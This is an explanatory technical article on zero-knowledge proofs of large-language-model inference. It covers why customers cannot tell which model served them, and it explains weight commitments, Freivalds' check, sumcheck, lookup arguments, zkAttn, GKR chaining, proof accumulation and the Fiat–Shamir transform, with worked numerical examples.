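# Zero-knowledge proofs for frontier-scale model inference: what is still undemonstrated and what a narrow proof covers

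## What a zero-knowledge proof of inference is

Inference is running a trained AI model to answer a request. A zero-knowledge proof of inference is a file that an AI provider sends with a model's reply. It lets anyone check that one particular model produced the reply, without learning the numbers that make up the model.

Such proofs are needed because most people use large language models on somebody else's machines, sending a prompt over the internet and getting text back. Solberg's *Sable* (2026), which describes one proof system, notes that the customer cannot tell which model wrote the text, whether the provider ran a coarser copy of the model than it advertised, or whether it cut the answer short. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, says a provider might swap in a smaller model because it costs less to run. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026)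 mentions other possible culprits, including routing services that substitute another model to save money and attackers who tamper with the text on its way. An outside evaluator, such as an institute that tests models for dangerous abilities, also cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one customers get, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) points out.

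Customers can detect a substituted model from the text of its replies only statistically, and with many samples. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried statistical tests on outputs, benchmark scores and token probabilities against providers who substitute at random or who behave well only on benchmarks, and they describe detection from outside as difficult. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports a method that does better. In 13 of 16 trial settings, it had a detection rate of at least 69% against a provider who swapped out 10% of replies, with a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 plain honest services. This is useful for policing a provider over a batch of requests, but a substitution of this kind can't be detected from any single reply, which may be what a customer cares about.

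Customers cannot check a provider's output by rerunning the model, because owners refuse to hand it over. Wang (2025) explains in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* that the model's weights cost an enormous amount to train and are the core of the company's advantage. Most customers could not run a large model anyway.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026. It can prove replies from a 400-billion-parameter model, but only for a version that uses integer arithmetic and chooses words without randomness, and only on at most 1,024 tokens. It takes 70 to 95 times the processor time of ordinary processing, according to the article. No one has yet demonstrated a proof at that size under the conditions of everyday service, which include long conversations, floating-point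 arithmetic and random sampling.

### What a language model computes in one request

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Solberg's running example, Qwen2.5-32B, has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens. It is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters. The parameters, also called weights, are the numbers set by training. This model has about 32 billion of them, most arranged in large tables called matrices.

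Each token of the prompt becomes a row of 5,120 numbers. The rows then pass through 64 layers, each of which multiplies them by its own weight matrices, lets each position draw on the positions before it (a step called attention), and applies a few functions that are not simple multiplications and additions. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The serving program uses these scores to choose the next token. It can take the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen (sampling).

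A model can process text that already exists, such as the prompt, in parallel at each layer, which is called prefill. It has to generate new tokens one at a time, because each depends on the last, and this is called decoding. The proof is made after the reply is finished, when all the tokens are already available. Each position depends only on earlier ones, and Solberg notes that in exact arithmetic a single parallel pass over the prompt and the finished reply gives the same scores as the original token-by-token run. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of 200, the prover has to account for one pass over 1,199 positions (the last token is never fed back into the model) rather than 200 separate runs.

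The mixture-of-experts design used in current models also affects what a proof has to cover. In this design, a small gating network picks a few of many specialised blocks, called experts, to process each token. Each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts, and a token uses 8. By Solberg's count, Llama 4 Maverick, the model in Anthropic's demonstration, has 400.7 billion parameters, of which a token uses 16.15 billion, or about 4%. The total parameter count therefore overstates the arithmetic per token. But the proof also has to cover the gating, because otherwise a provider could send tokens to whichever experts it liked.

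The other is quantisation, which means storing the weights or doing the arithmetic at lower precision. In the Sable system, every weight is a whole number between −127 and 127, and a scale factor for each column of a matrix restores the values to roughly their original size. Quantisation makes a model cheaper to run but changes some of its answers. For a proof, a quantised copy is therefore a different model from the original, even if a provider sells both under the same name.

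### Prover, verifier and commitment

The prover, here the AI provider, makes the proof. The verifier, who may be a customer, an auditor or a regulator, checks it. The proof establishes an exact mathematical claim, called the statement, and much of this subject depends on reading the statement closely.

A statement about a particular model must identify that model without showing its weights. The provider does this with a weight commitment, a short value that it computes from the weights and publishes in advance. Wang gives a cryptographic hash as the typical example. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that produce the same string, so the provider can't later claim that the commitment stood for other weights. For a closed model, the commitment must also be hiding, which means that neither the commitment nor its later use reveals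 anything about the weights.

A commitment is a string that doesn't identify a model by itself, so someone has to link it to a model's name. Solberg insists that the verifier must never get the commitment from the server that answers the request. If the server could supply a new commitment with each reply, it could commit to a cheaper model and correctly prove that the cheaper model had answered. Anyone can check the link for an open-weight model by downloading the model and recomputing the commitment, but customers of a closed-weight model need some other reason to trust the link.

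### Four guarantees

Completeness means that an honest prover can produce a proof that the verifier will accept. If the provider runs the committed model on "The capital of France is" and gets "Paris" as the next token, it can prove that it did. Practical systems sometimes fall slightly short of this. On rare inputs, a number in Sable's computation leaves its permitted range, and the honest prover issues no proof.

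Soundness protects the verifier by ensuring that a prover has only a negligible probability of getting a false statement accepted. Suppose the provider has committed to a large model whose next token would be "Paris", but answers with a small model that produces "Lyon". The provider should then be unable to produce a proof that the verifier accepts. If the small model also produces "Paris", the statement is true, but the provider still has to do the large model's computation to prove it. For Sable, Solberg derives an error of 2<sup>−103</sup>, roughly one in 10<sup>31</sup>, for each hash a cheating prover computes, under the idealising assumption that the hash function behaves like a random one. The total risk grows in proportion to the number of hashes, and 2<sup>−103</sup> is small enough to allow for a cheating prover with a great deal of hardware. Systems whose soundness holds only against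 provers with limited computing power are strictly called arguments, but in everyday usage they are called proofs too.

Zero knowledge protects the prover. The verifier learns that the statement is true and nothing else, so that a customer who collects a million proofs knows no more about the weights than the commitment, the prompts and the replies already gave away. It is easy to take this property for granted, and Sable is a good illustration of what happens without it. Its prover stretches each column of 2<sup>23</sup> weights into 2<sup>24</sup> numbers with an error-correcting code, such that any half of the longer list determines the whole column. Each proof reveals 153 randomly chosen groups of four numbers out of 2<sup>22</sup> groups. After *T* proofs an observer holds, on average, a fraction

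$$1 - e^{-153T/2^{22}}$$

of the list, and this passes one half when *T* is about 2<sup>22</sup> · ln 2 / 153, or 19,000. From there, ordinary linear algebra recovers every weight. A busy service answers 19,000 requests very quickly. Solberg says plainly that a provider who served a closed model this way would be publishing it, and he offers the system as built for open-weight models only.

Succinctness means that the proof is short and quick to check compared with the computation it covers, so an auditor without a data centre should be able to check it. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B is 134.8 MiB and takes about 19 seconds to check on one processor core. The model's weights at 8 bits each would fill some 32 gigabytes, and the verifier never needs them. The proof is long by the standards of cryptography, where some proofs fit in a few hundred bytes, but the scheme is usable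 because checking takes much less work than proving. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) identifies succinctness and the secrecy of the prover's data as the properties that matter most for machine learning.

A zkSNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a proof that has all of these properties and needs no back-and-forth between the parties. The provider makes it once, and anyone can check it later.

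### The basic statement

Write *C* for the published commitment, *W* for the weights, *f* for the model's architecture together with its rule for choosing tokens, *x* for the input and *y* for the output. The basic statement of a proof of inference is

$$\exists\, W:\quad \mathrm{Open}(C, W) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad f(W, x) = y .$$

In words: there exist weights *W* that open the commitment *C*, and running architecture *f* with those weights on *x* gives *y*.

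The verifier knows *C*, *f*, *x* and *y*, which are called the public input. The prover hides *W* and every intermediate number in the forward pass, since those numbers would help an outsider reconstruct the weights. Together, the hidden values are called the witness.

"There exist" is slightly too weak. A hash is far shorter than the weights, so an astronomical number of weight sets must share any given hash, even though nobody can find two of them. The statement could therefore be true because of weights that no one has ever seen. The words "of knowledge" in zkSNARK add the missing requirement that a prover who convinces the verifier must possess a suitable *W*, and the only one it can feasibly possess is the one it committed to.

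The architecture (the number of layers, their widths and the number of experts) is public. Infobae reports that FlashProve hides only the weights, and a follow-up design, *FlashProve-Next* (2026), is designed to conceal the architecture too, presumably because a company may regard it as a trade secret. The input *x* is public in the sense that whoever checks the proof must have it, but it need not be published. It includes every token that went into the model. Providers often put a system prompt before the customer's text. A customer who can't see that prompt can't reconstruct the sequence the proof covers, so Solberg's verifier rejects the proof.

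Replies longer than one token call for a more careful version. In Solberg's formulation the statement also contains a decoding policy (how random the choice is, the maximum length, which tokens end a reply) and a random number from the customer. For a reply of *G* tokens it requires, for every *t* from 1 to *G*,

$$y_t = D\big(F(W,\; x \,\Vert\, y_{<t}),\; r,\; t\big),$$

where *F* gives the scores after the prompt *x* and the reply so far, *D* is the policy's rule for choosing a token, and *r* is a seed that determines any random draws. The seed comes from a hash of the customer's number, the commitment, the prompt and the policy, so the provider can't shop around for a seed that leads to the reply it prefers, short of refusing requests until a convenient one turns up. The statement must also include a stopping rule: the reply ends at an end token or at the maximum length and nowhere else.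 Without that rule, the first three sentences of a correct ten-sentence answer would pass as a correct answer, since each token in them is right.

### Signatures, truth and encryption

Mint's *What is FlashProve?* compares the system to the cryptographic signatures that let the recipient of an email verify its sender. The comparison is fair as far as it goes, because in both cases the recipient checks something against a published value. But a signature ties a text to whoever holds the signing key. A provider can sign the output of a small model, or a paragraph that an employee typed, and the signature will be perfectly valid. A proof of inference ties the text to a computation, and holding a key does not help anyone fake it. (Hardware attestation, a chip's signed report on the software it runs, still depends on trust in the chip and its maker.)

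A valid proof also doesn't show that the reply is true. If the committed model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, f(W, x) = y still holds and the proof is valid. Proving something about a model's quality requires a different statement. In what Peng and colleagues call verifiable testing, for example, the provider proves that a committed model reached a certain accuracy on a declared set of test questions, though even this gives little information about whether the next answer is correct.

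People probably confuse zero-knowledge proofs with encryption because "zero knowledge" sounds like a promise of privacy to the customer. The proof keeps the provider's weights secret from the customer, but the provider still reads the unencrypted prompt, as it does today. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it cannot read, would hide the prompt, but it offers no verification, according to Peng and colleagues' comparison of techniques. A server could run the wrong model on the encrypted prompt, and the customer would decrypt a wrong answer without noticing. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) shows how a service that already hides prompts can use the same mechanism to provide some verification. On one forward pass of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, this was about 15 times faster than the leading zero-knowledge method, though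 its guarantees differ from those of a zero-knowledge proof.

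## How a forward pass is turned into a proof

A verifier with the weights and a data centre could check the basic statement, f(W, x) = y, by running the model again. A proof system replaces the rerun with checks on random combinations of the numbers in the computation. Systems for language models use quite different components but follow much the same steps. The provider commits to the weights, runs the model and records the intermediate values, proves each operation, links the operations together, and then removes the interaction between prover and verifier so that the proof can be sent as a file.

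All the arithmetic takes place in a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 for some large prime *p*, with results wrapping around at *p*. If *p* were 101, then 60 + 50 would be 9, and 100 would act as −1. Field arithmetic involves no rounding, so results can be compared for exact equality, and every check below depends on that. Models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, so they have to be converted to integers first, which changes them slightly.

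### Committing to the weights

The commitment has to let a verifier request the value at one point of a polynomial built from the weights, which is much less data than the weights themselves. A plain hash would also fix the weights, but a verifier could use it only by obtaining the whole file and hashing it again.

One can write any table of numbers as a polynomial. Take four weights, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and label their positions 00, 01, 10 and 11. The polynomial

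$$w(x_1,x_2)=5(1-x_1)(1-x_2)+6(1-x_1)x_2+7x_1(1-x_2)+8x_1x_2=5+2x_1+x_2$$

equals 5 at (0, 0), 6 at (0, 1), 7 at (1, 0) and 8 at (1, 1). Mathematicians call it the multilinear extension of the table, and it is the only polynomial without squares or higher powers that matches all four entries. It also has values at points where the table has no entry, such as w(3, 4) = 15. If the provider changes the last weight from 8 to 9, the polynomial gains a term *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> and its value at (3, 4) jumps to 27.

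Changing one entry of a matrix therefore changes the value of its polynomial at almost every point. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different polynomials of total degree *d* agree at a random point with probability at most *d*/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. A weight matrix of 5,120 by 5,120, padded with zeros to 8,192 by 8,192, becomes a polynomial in 26 variables with total degree at most 26. In a field of about 2<sup>256</sup> elements, the polynomials of two different matrices agree at a random point with probability at most 26/2<sup>256</sup>, so comparing one value is, for practical purposes, as good as comparing all 26 million entries.

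A polynomial commitment scheme lets the provider publish a short commitment to such a polynomial and later prove its value at any point the verifier chooses, without revealing anything else about it. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), the first proof system designed specifically for large language models, uses a scheme called Hyrax. For a table of *D* numbers, the size of the commitment and the verifier's work grow with the square root of *D*, while the size of the proof of a value grows with the logarithm of *D*.

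*ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025), a system that accepts many kinds of model, instead uses the KZG scheme, in which the commitment is a single element however long the polynomial is. KZG relies on the fact that f(*x*) = *y* exactly when *X* − *x* divides f(*X*) − *y* without remainder. The prover commits to the quotient, and the verifier checks the division at one secret point, using disguised powers of that point. Unlike Hyrax, KZG needs a group of people to prepare these powers beforehand. Anyone who learned the secret point could prove false values, but nobody can recover it as long as one member of the group was honest.

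The choice of commitment scheme is fairly independent of the rest of the proof system. a16z crypto's *Jolt Alpha*, the manual for a proof system for ordinary programs, describes two schemes that work with the same proof design, one based on elliptic curves and one on lattices. The choice still matters for large models. *TensorCommitments* (2026) objects to schemes like KZG because they flatten a model into long vectors and encode each as a polynomial in one variable, whose degree grows with the size of the model.

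The provider commits once per model, not once per request. Help Net Security reports that this step takes about 39 minutes for FlashProve and that the commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests. A customer downloads 6.5 MB.

### Recording the run

The provider now runs the model over the prompt and the finished reply, and keeps results that an ordinary server would discard. For the 1,199-position request on Qwen2.5-32B, one table of row values holds 1,199 × 5,120 numbers, about 6.1 million, and each of the 64 layers produces several such tables. The prover also records numbers that the model does not use, such as the remainder from each rounding, because some later checks need them.

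This record makes up most of the witness. By itself it doesn't prove anything to a verifier, because a dishonest provider could fill it with whatever numbers lead to the reply it wants. The rest of the construction shows that the numbers in the record are consistent with the model's rules.

### Freivalds' check

Most of the arithmetic in a forward pass is matrix multiplication, and it's much easier to check a product than to compute one. Freivalds showed how in 1977. Suppose a prover claims that *AB* = *C*, with

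$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The verifier picks a random vector, say *r* = (1, 2), and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. Here *Br* is (17, 23), so *A*(*Br*) is (63, 143), and *Cr* is also (63, 143). If the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50, *Cr* would be (63, 145) and the verifier would reject the claim.

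The brackets save work because they let the check multiply only matrices by vectors. Each of these products takes *n*<sup>2</sup> multiplications, and the check computes three of them. Computing the whole matrix product by the schoolbook method takes *n*<sup>3</sup>. For *n* = 5,120, the check takes about 79 million multiplications, compared with 134 billion for the whole product.

If *C* differs from *AB*, a random *r* fails to reveal the error with probability at most 1/|F|. This is because some row of *C* − *AB* contains a non-zero entry, and once the other coordinates of *r* are fixed, exactly one value of the coordinate that multiplies this entry makes the row's product with *r* zero.

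This argument assumes that the prover fixed *C* before it learned *r*. A prover who knows in advance that *r* will be (1, 2) can replace the second row of *C* with (45, 49). Both entries are wrong, but the check passes because 45 + 2 · 49 is 143, the same value the true row gives. With *r* = (1, 3), the check would fail, because the forged row gives 192 and the true row gives 193. Every protocol in this section has the same weakness, so its security depends on the order of the messages as well as their content.

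Freivalds' check isn't enough for a proof of inference because the verifier has to hold all three matrices: the two being multiplied and their product. One usually contains secret weights, and the other two each contain millions of intermediate values.

### The sumcheck protocol

The sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, lets a verifier check a sum with a huge number of terms while evaluating the summed expression at only one random point.

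Write *a*, *b* and *c* for the multilinear extensions of *A*, *B* and *C*. An entry of a matrix product is a sum over the inner index, and the same relation holds for the polynomials at any point (*u*, *v*):

$$c(u,v)=\sum_{i} a(u,i)\,b(i,v),$$

where *i* runs over the inner index in binary. Freivalds' check combines the columns of *C* at random. This formula combines the rows as well, so that a claim about the whole matrix shrinks to a claim about one number.

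In general the prover makes a claim about *H*, the total of a polynomial *g* over all 2<sup>*v*</sup> ways of setting its *v* variables to 0 or 1:

$$H=\sum_{b\in\{0,1\}^v} g(b).$$

Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, sets out the protocol as follows, with one round for each variable.

1. The prover sends a polynomial *g*<sub>1</sub>(*X*), which should be the sum with the first variable left open and the others summed over 0 and 1. The verifier checks that *g*<sub>1</sub>(0) + *g*<sub>1</sub>(1) = *H* and that the degree is no higher than it should be.
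2. The verifier sends a random field element *r*<sub>1</sub>. The prover fixes the first variable at *r*<sub>1</sub> and sends *g*<sub>2</sub>(*X*), with the second variable open. The verifier checks that *g*<sub>2</sub>(0) + *g*<sub>2</sub>(1) = *g*<sub>1</sub>(*r*<sub>1</sub>), and they go on in this way through all the variables.
3. After the last round the verifier evaluates *g* itself at (*r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r<sub>v</sub>*) and compares the result with *g<sub>v</sub>*(*r<sub>v</sub>*).

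The 2 × 2 example needs a single round. The polynomials are a(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y, b(y, z) = 5 + 2y + z and c(x, z) = 19 + 24x + 3z + 4xz. Let the verifier choose the point (2, 3), where *c* equals 100. The prover sends

$$g_1(X)=a(2,X)\,b(X,3)=(5+X)(8+2X)=40+18X+2X^2.$$

The verifier finds *g*<sub>1</sub>(0) + *g*<sub>1</sub>(1) = 40 + 60 = 100, as claimed. It then picks *r*<sub>1</sub> = 4 and gets *g*<sub>1</sub>(4) = 144. This equals the product of the true values, a(2, 4) = 9 and b(4, 3) = 16.

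With the forged entry 51, *c* would equal 106 at (2, 3). The prover would have to send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add to 106, such as 43 + 18X + 2X². At 4 this polynomial equals 147 instead of 144, so the last check fails.

The soundness error follows from the same reasoning. If *H* is false, an honest *g*<sub>1</sub> fails the first check, so a cheating prover has to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so the random *r*<sub>1</sub> falls on one of them with probability at most *d*/|F|. If it does not, the claim for the next round is false as well, and the prover has the same problem again. Over all the rounds the error is therefore at most

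$$\frac{v\,d}{|\mathbb F|}.$$

A product with an inner dimension of 5,120, padded to 8,192, takes 13 rounds of degree 2. The error is at most 26/|F|, and the prover sends 39 field elements, against matrices with millions of entries. (The random choice of the first point adds a similarly small term.)

The proof also adds little work for the prover, which can use its fastest matrix multiplication routine. Thaler shows that if an algorithm multiplies two *n* × *n* matrices in time T(*n*), a prover can produce the product and its proof in time T(*n*) + O(*n*<sup>2</sup>), so the added work is proportional to the size of the matrices. The prover collapses the rows of *A* into one vector and the columns of *B* into another, then runs sumcheck on these two vectors of length *n*. Freivalds' check has an equally fast prover, as Thaler points out, but sumcheck is much better suited to computations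 that multiply matrices repeatedly.

For rectangular matrices, Sun and colleagues give the prover's extra work as *mn* + *np*, up to a constant, while the multiplication itself takes *mnp* steps. With 1,199 positions and a square weight matrix, the extra work is about 32 million steps, roughly a thousandth of the 31 billion in the multiplication. With a single position, it would be as large as the multiplication, so the prover benefits greatly from being able to treat the whole reply as one parallel pass. These counts treat a field operation as one machine step, which understates the prover's extra work because AI chips multiply small integers much faster than field elements.

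Sumcheck as described is not zero-knowledge. The coefficients 40, 18 and 2 depend on the entries of *A* and *B*, so someone who collected enough such coefficients could solve for the weights. Provers commonly fix this by first committing to a random polynomial, then running the protocol on a random combination of that polynomial and *g*. According to Sun and colleagues, this masking adds negligible computation.

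### Lookup arguments for everything else

Sumcheck handles additions and multiplications. But a language model also takes exponentials (in the softmax function, which turns attention scores into weights that add up to one), divides by square roots (in normalisation, which keeps the numbers in each row at a similar size), and applies curved activation functions. Neither these operations nor rounding can be written concisely in field operations. Earlier sumcheck systems split every number into bits and proved the function bit by bit, which made the prover slow and limited which functions it could handle.

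In a lookup argument, the prover and verifier agree on a table of all the permitted values, and the prover shows that every number in a hidden list appears in that table. To prove that y = f(x), they use a table that lists every input with its correct output.

In zkLLM this part is called tlookup, and it rests on an identity between fractions. Let *S*<sub>1</sub>, …, *S<sub>D</sub>* be the hidden list and *T*<sub>1</sub>, …, *T<sub>N</sub>* the public table. Every *S<sub>i</sub>* appears in the table if and only if there are numbers *m<sub>j</sub>* for which

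$$\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{1}{X+S_i}=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{m_j}{X+T_j}$$

holds as an identity in *X*. An honest prover takes *m<sub>j</sub>* to be the number of times that *T<sub>j</sub>* occurs in the list. For the table (0, 1, 2, 3) and the list (1, 3, 1, 0), the counts are (1, 2, 0, 1), and at *X* = 1 both sides equal 2.25. If the list contained a 5, the left side would have the term 1/(*X* + 5), which blows up at *X* = −5. Nothing on the right can match that.

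The prover first commits to the list and the counts. The verifier then sends a random value β for *X*. The prover commits to the fractions 1/(β + *S<sub>i</sub>*) and 1/(β + *T<sub>j</sub>*), and a sumcheck shows that each is the correct inverse and that the two sides are equal. The prover can compute the counts in one pass over the list and all the fractions in parallel, which suits a GPU. Sun and colleagues contrast this with earlier lookup arguments, where the prover had to work through the list largely in sequence. To check an input–output pair, the verifier sends another random number α, and the prover looks up x + αy in a table that combines inputs and outputs in the same way.

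Setty, Thaler and Wahby describe another family of lookup arguments in *Unlocking the lookup singularity with Lasso*. For *m* lookups in a table of size *n*, the prover commits to only *m* + *n* field elements. These are all small numbers, so committing to them takes less computation in some schemes.

The main difficulty is the size of the table. ReLU, for example, is an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In an integer model its input is usually the result of a multiplication, so the prover also has to divide by a scale factor and round. If the scale factor and the range of outputs are both 2<sup>16</sup>, a single table of all possible inputs has 2<sup>32</sup> entries, over four billion. Sun and colleagues split each input into a rounded quotient and a remainder. With a scale factor of 16, 75 becomes 16 · 5 − 5. The prover uses one table to show that the remainder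 is in range and another to look up ReLU of the quotient. When the scale factor and output range are both 2<sup>16</sup>, the two tables have 131,072 entries in total.

Other systems make similar compromises. Peng and colleagues describe one that splits wide inputs into pieces of 5 to 12 bits. *NanoZK* (2026) uses 16-bit tables for softmax, normalisation and two common activation functions. It reports that the tables change perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, by less than 10<sup>−4</sup>. Its measured proofs, however, cover only very small transformer blocks.

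### Softmax in zkLLM

Each softmax output depends on a whole row of scores, so splitting the input is not enough, and a table of all possible rows would be too large to build. Sun and colleagues designed a separate protocol, zkAttn, which uses two properties of the exponential function.

The attention scores come from a matrix product, which sumcheck covers. Softmax then takes the exponential of every score in a row and divides by the row's total. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the result, so the prover can avoid the division by choosing a number that makes the exponentials add up to one. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, that number is about 2.41, which gives shifted scores of −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Their exponentials are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

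The prover doesn't need to prove the 2.41 directly, which would be awkward because it is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. It can use any shift, provided it shows that the row of outputs adds up to one. A shift of 2 would give outputs of 1, 0.37 and 0.14, which total 1.50, so the check would fail.

That leaves the exponential of a single number, which can still have a wide range. Here the prover uses the rule that the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. It writes the shifted score, with its sign reversed, in digits. For a number below 65,536 with two digits *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>0</sub> in base 256,

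$$e^{-x/s}=e^{-256x_1/s}\cdot e^{-x_0/s},$$

where *s* is a scale factor. Two tables of 256 entries replace one of 65,536, and the prover multiplies the two results. Some digits need even less. If any of the highest digits is non-zero, the exponential is so close to zero that the table simply returns zero, and the lowest digits change so little that their factor is fixed at one. A last matrix product applies the finished attention weights.

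Rounding prevents the rows from adding up to exactly one, so the protocol accepts totals within a set tolerance. If two neighbouring shifts both give totals within the tolerance, a prover can pick either, and can therefore prove slightly different outputs for the same input. Sun and colleagues bound the numerical error, which shows that the result stays close to ordinary softmax but doesn't guarantee that each input has only one provable output.

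The remaining functions are built from the same parts. The sigmoid function, which the activation functions in current models depend on, is a softmax over the two scores *z* and 0. The activation function GELU is approximated using the sigmoid. Normalisation takes two lookups in a row, one to scale the input down and one to compute the inverse square root.

Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score. To prove that choice, the prover can subtract every other token's score from the chosen token's and look up each difference in a table of non-negative numbers. This shows the verifier that no other token scored higher, without revealing any of the scores.

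### Linking the operations

To prove inference, the provider must prove that each operation was computed correctly and that each operation's output table is the next operation's input table. Otherwise, it could prove the first layer on one prompt and the second layer on another.

The method that takes the least computation goes back to a protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, known as GKR. It relies on a sumcheck ending with claims about its inputs. Suppose two layers have no activation function between them, so that *H* = *XW*<sub>1</sub> and *Y* = *HW*<sub>2</sub>. The verifier knows the output *Y* and evaluates *Y*'s polynomial at a random point. A sumcheck turns this into claims about one value of *H* and one value of *W*<sub>2</sub>. The provider proves the claim about *W*<sub>2</sub> from the weight commitment. A second sumcheck turns the claim about *H* into claims about *W*<sub>1</sub>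 and *X*. The provider proves the claim about *W*<sub>1</sub> in the same way, and the verifier computes the value of *X* itself, because *X* comes from the input.

The verifier never sees *H*, and the prover never commits to it. If an entry of *H* were wrong, a later claim in the chain would also be false (except with negligible probability), and the verifier would catch the error when checking the claims about the weights or the input. Thaler describes the general version for a layered circuit of additions and multiplications, where the verifier sees only the input and output layers in full. It works best when the wiring between layers follows a regular pattern, as it does in matrix multiplication. When several later operations use the same table, as often happens in a transformer, the verifier can combine the resulting claims using random coefficients.

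Sun and colleagues build zkLLM proofs this way, from the output back to the weights. GKR spares the prover from committing to the intermediate values between arithmetic operations, but everything that passes through a lookup still needs a commitment, because a lookup argument works only on a list that the prover has already fixed. For each attention table in zkAttn, the prover commits to the scores, the shifts, every table of digits, the looked-up results, the outputs and the row totals. A request with 1,199 positions has 1,199<sup>2</sup> scores per attention head, about 1.4 million, and each table of digits is just as large. Even so, Sun and colleagues proved inference for models of up to 13 billion parameters with this design.

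Chen and colleagues' ZKTorch, by contrast, has the prover commit to every table in the run. The commitment to one operation's output is also the commitment to the next one's input, which links the operations. ZKTorch breaks a model down into 20 kinds of small operation, called basic blocks, each with its own short protocol. To check the addition of two hidden vectors, for example, the verifier adds their commitments and compares the result with the commitment to the sum, which takes almost no computation.

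This takes more commitments than GKR but is much more general. The 20 blocks cover 61 kinds of model layer, including those in image-recognition networks, which zkLLM can't handle. Each block's proof also depends only on the commitments around it, while a GKR chain has to run from the end of the model to the beginning.

### Merging many proofs

Breaking a model into small blocks produces many small proofs, up to 100,000 in ZKTorch. Sending them all would make the overall proof long and slow to check. Accumulation folds them together, so the verifier makes one computationally intensive check at the end.

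Suppose two blocks claim that 2 · 3 = 6 and 4 · 5 = 20. The verifier could check a random mixture of the two claims, by multiplying the first by a random γ and adding the second. With γ = 10 this gives the factors 24 and 35 and the result 80. Of course 24 · 35 isn't 80, because multiplying out the mixture produces cross terms. The scheme therefore uses a looser form of the claim,

$$a\,b=\mu\,c+e,$$

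with two extra numbers. An ordinary claim has μ = 1 and *e* = 0. In the mixture μ is γ + 1, or 11, and *e* is γ times a correction that the prover has to send before it learns γ. Here the correction is −4, so *e* is −40, and 24 · 35 = 840 = 11 · 80 − 40.

Suppose the second claim had been 4 · 5 = 21. The mixed result is 81, and the prover needs *e* = 840 − 891 = −51. For a general γ, it needs *e* = −5γ − 1, but it has promised that *e* is γ times some fixed number. At most one value of γ makes the two equal, so a random γ exposes the false claim. In the real scheme, the numbers are commitments to whole tables, and the same algebra works without anyone opening the commitments.

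ZKTorch takes its accumulation scheme from an earlier one, Mira, which folds new proofs one at a time into a running total. Chen and colleagues noticed that a fresh proof is just a running total with μ = 1 and *e* = 0, so any two totals can merge. The prover can then work in a tree, merging pairs, then pairs of pairs. For 100,000 proofs that means 17 levels instead of 100,000 successive steps. (In practice the software merges proofs of the same kind.)

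Only 13 of ZKTorch's 20 blocks can be folded. The other seven include the blocks that prove sorting, which ZKTorch uses to find the largest number in a list or the top few. A greedy decoder needs to find the largest number for every token, and the gating network of a mixture-of-experts model needs to find the top few in every expert layer. Chen and colleagues describe the layers that need the unfoldable blocks as infrequent, which is true of the models they tested but would be less true of the large models in service today.

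Each block has its own proof, and the chance that any false claim gets through is at most the sum of the chances for the individual blocks. Each block's chance must therefore be smaller than the target for the whole forward pass. With 100,000 blocks, a chance of one millionth of the target for each keeps the total within a tenth of the target.

Proofs can also be merged by recursion, in which the prover proves that an earlier proof passed verification, so that only the new proof needs to be checked. Wang cuts large components of a model into rows and then into fixed-size segments, proves each segment, and merges the results step by step into a single proof whose size does not depend on the model. This adds work for the prover, which has to run a verifier inside a proof at every merge. Solberg leaves recursion for future work in Sable, whose proofs are 6 to 27 times larger than FlashProve's.

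### Removing the dialogue

The steps described so far need a verifier who sends random numbers at the right moments. The provider would have to interact live with each customer, and a later auditor could not trust the transcript, because the provider and customer might have agreed on the numbers beforehand.

The Fiat–Shamir method replaces the verifier's random challenges with the output of a hash function. For each challenge, the prover hashes the statement and all the messages so far. Anyone can repeat the hashing later to check the challenges. The prover can't predict the hash of a message before writing it, so it must still make each claim before it learns the challenge, as in the live protocol.

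The hash has to cover everything the prover could otherwise adjust. If the challenge in Freivalds' check came from a hash of *A* and *B* alone, the prover could compute that *r* is (1, 2) and then choose a *C* that passes the check despite the forged row (45, 49). A proof of inference therefore has to hash the weight commitment, the prompt, the reply and every earlier message.

The method also lets a cheating prover retry in private, which it can't do in a live conversation. If a challenge turns out badly, the prover alters its message a little and hashes again. In a field of 2<sup>32</sup> elements, a false sumcheck message of degree 2 survives each attempt with probability at most 2 in 2<sup>32</sup>, so a cheating prover could expect to succeed after about two billion hashes. At ten million hashes a second, that takes less than four minutes. Systems that compute in small fields therefore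 draw their challenges from a much larger extension of the field. Private retries are also why Solberg states Sable's soundness error per hash and not per proof.

The provider then sends a file of round polynomials, commitments and proofs of values. The verifier recomputes each challenge, checks that each round's polynomial agrees with the one before, and checks the final values against the weight commitment, the prompt and the reply.

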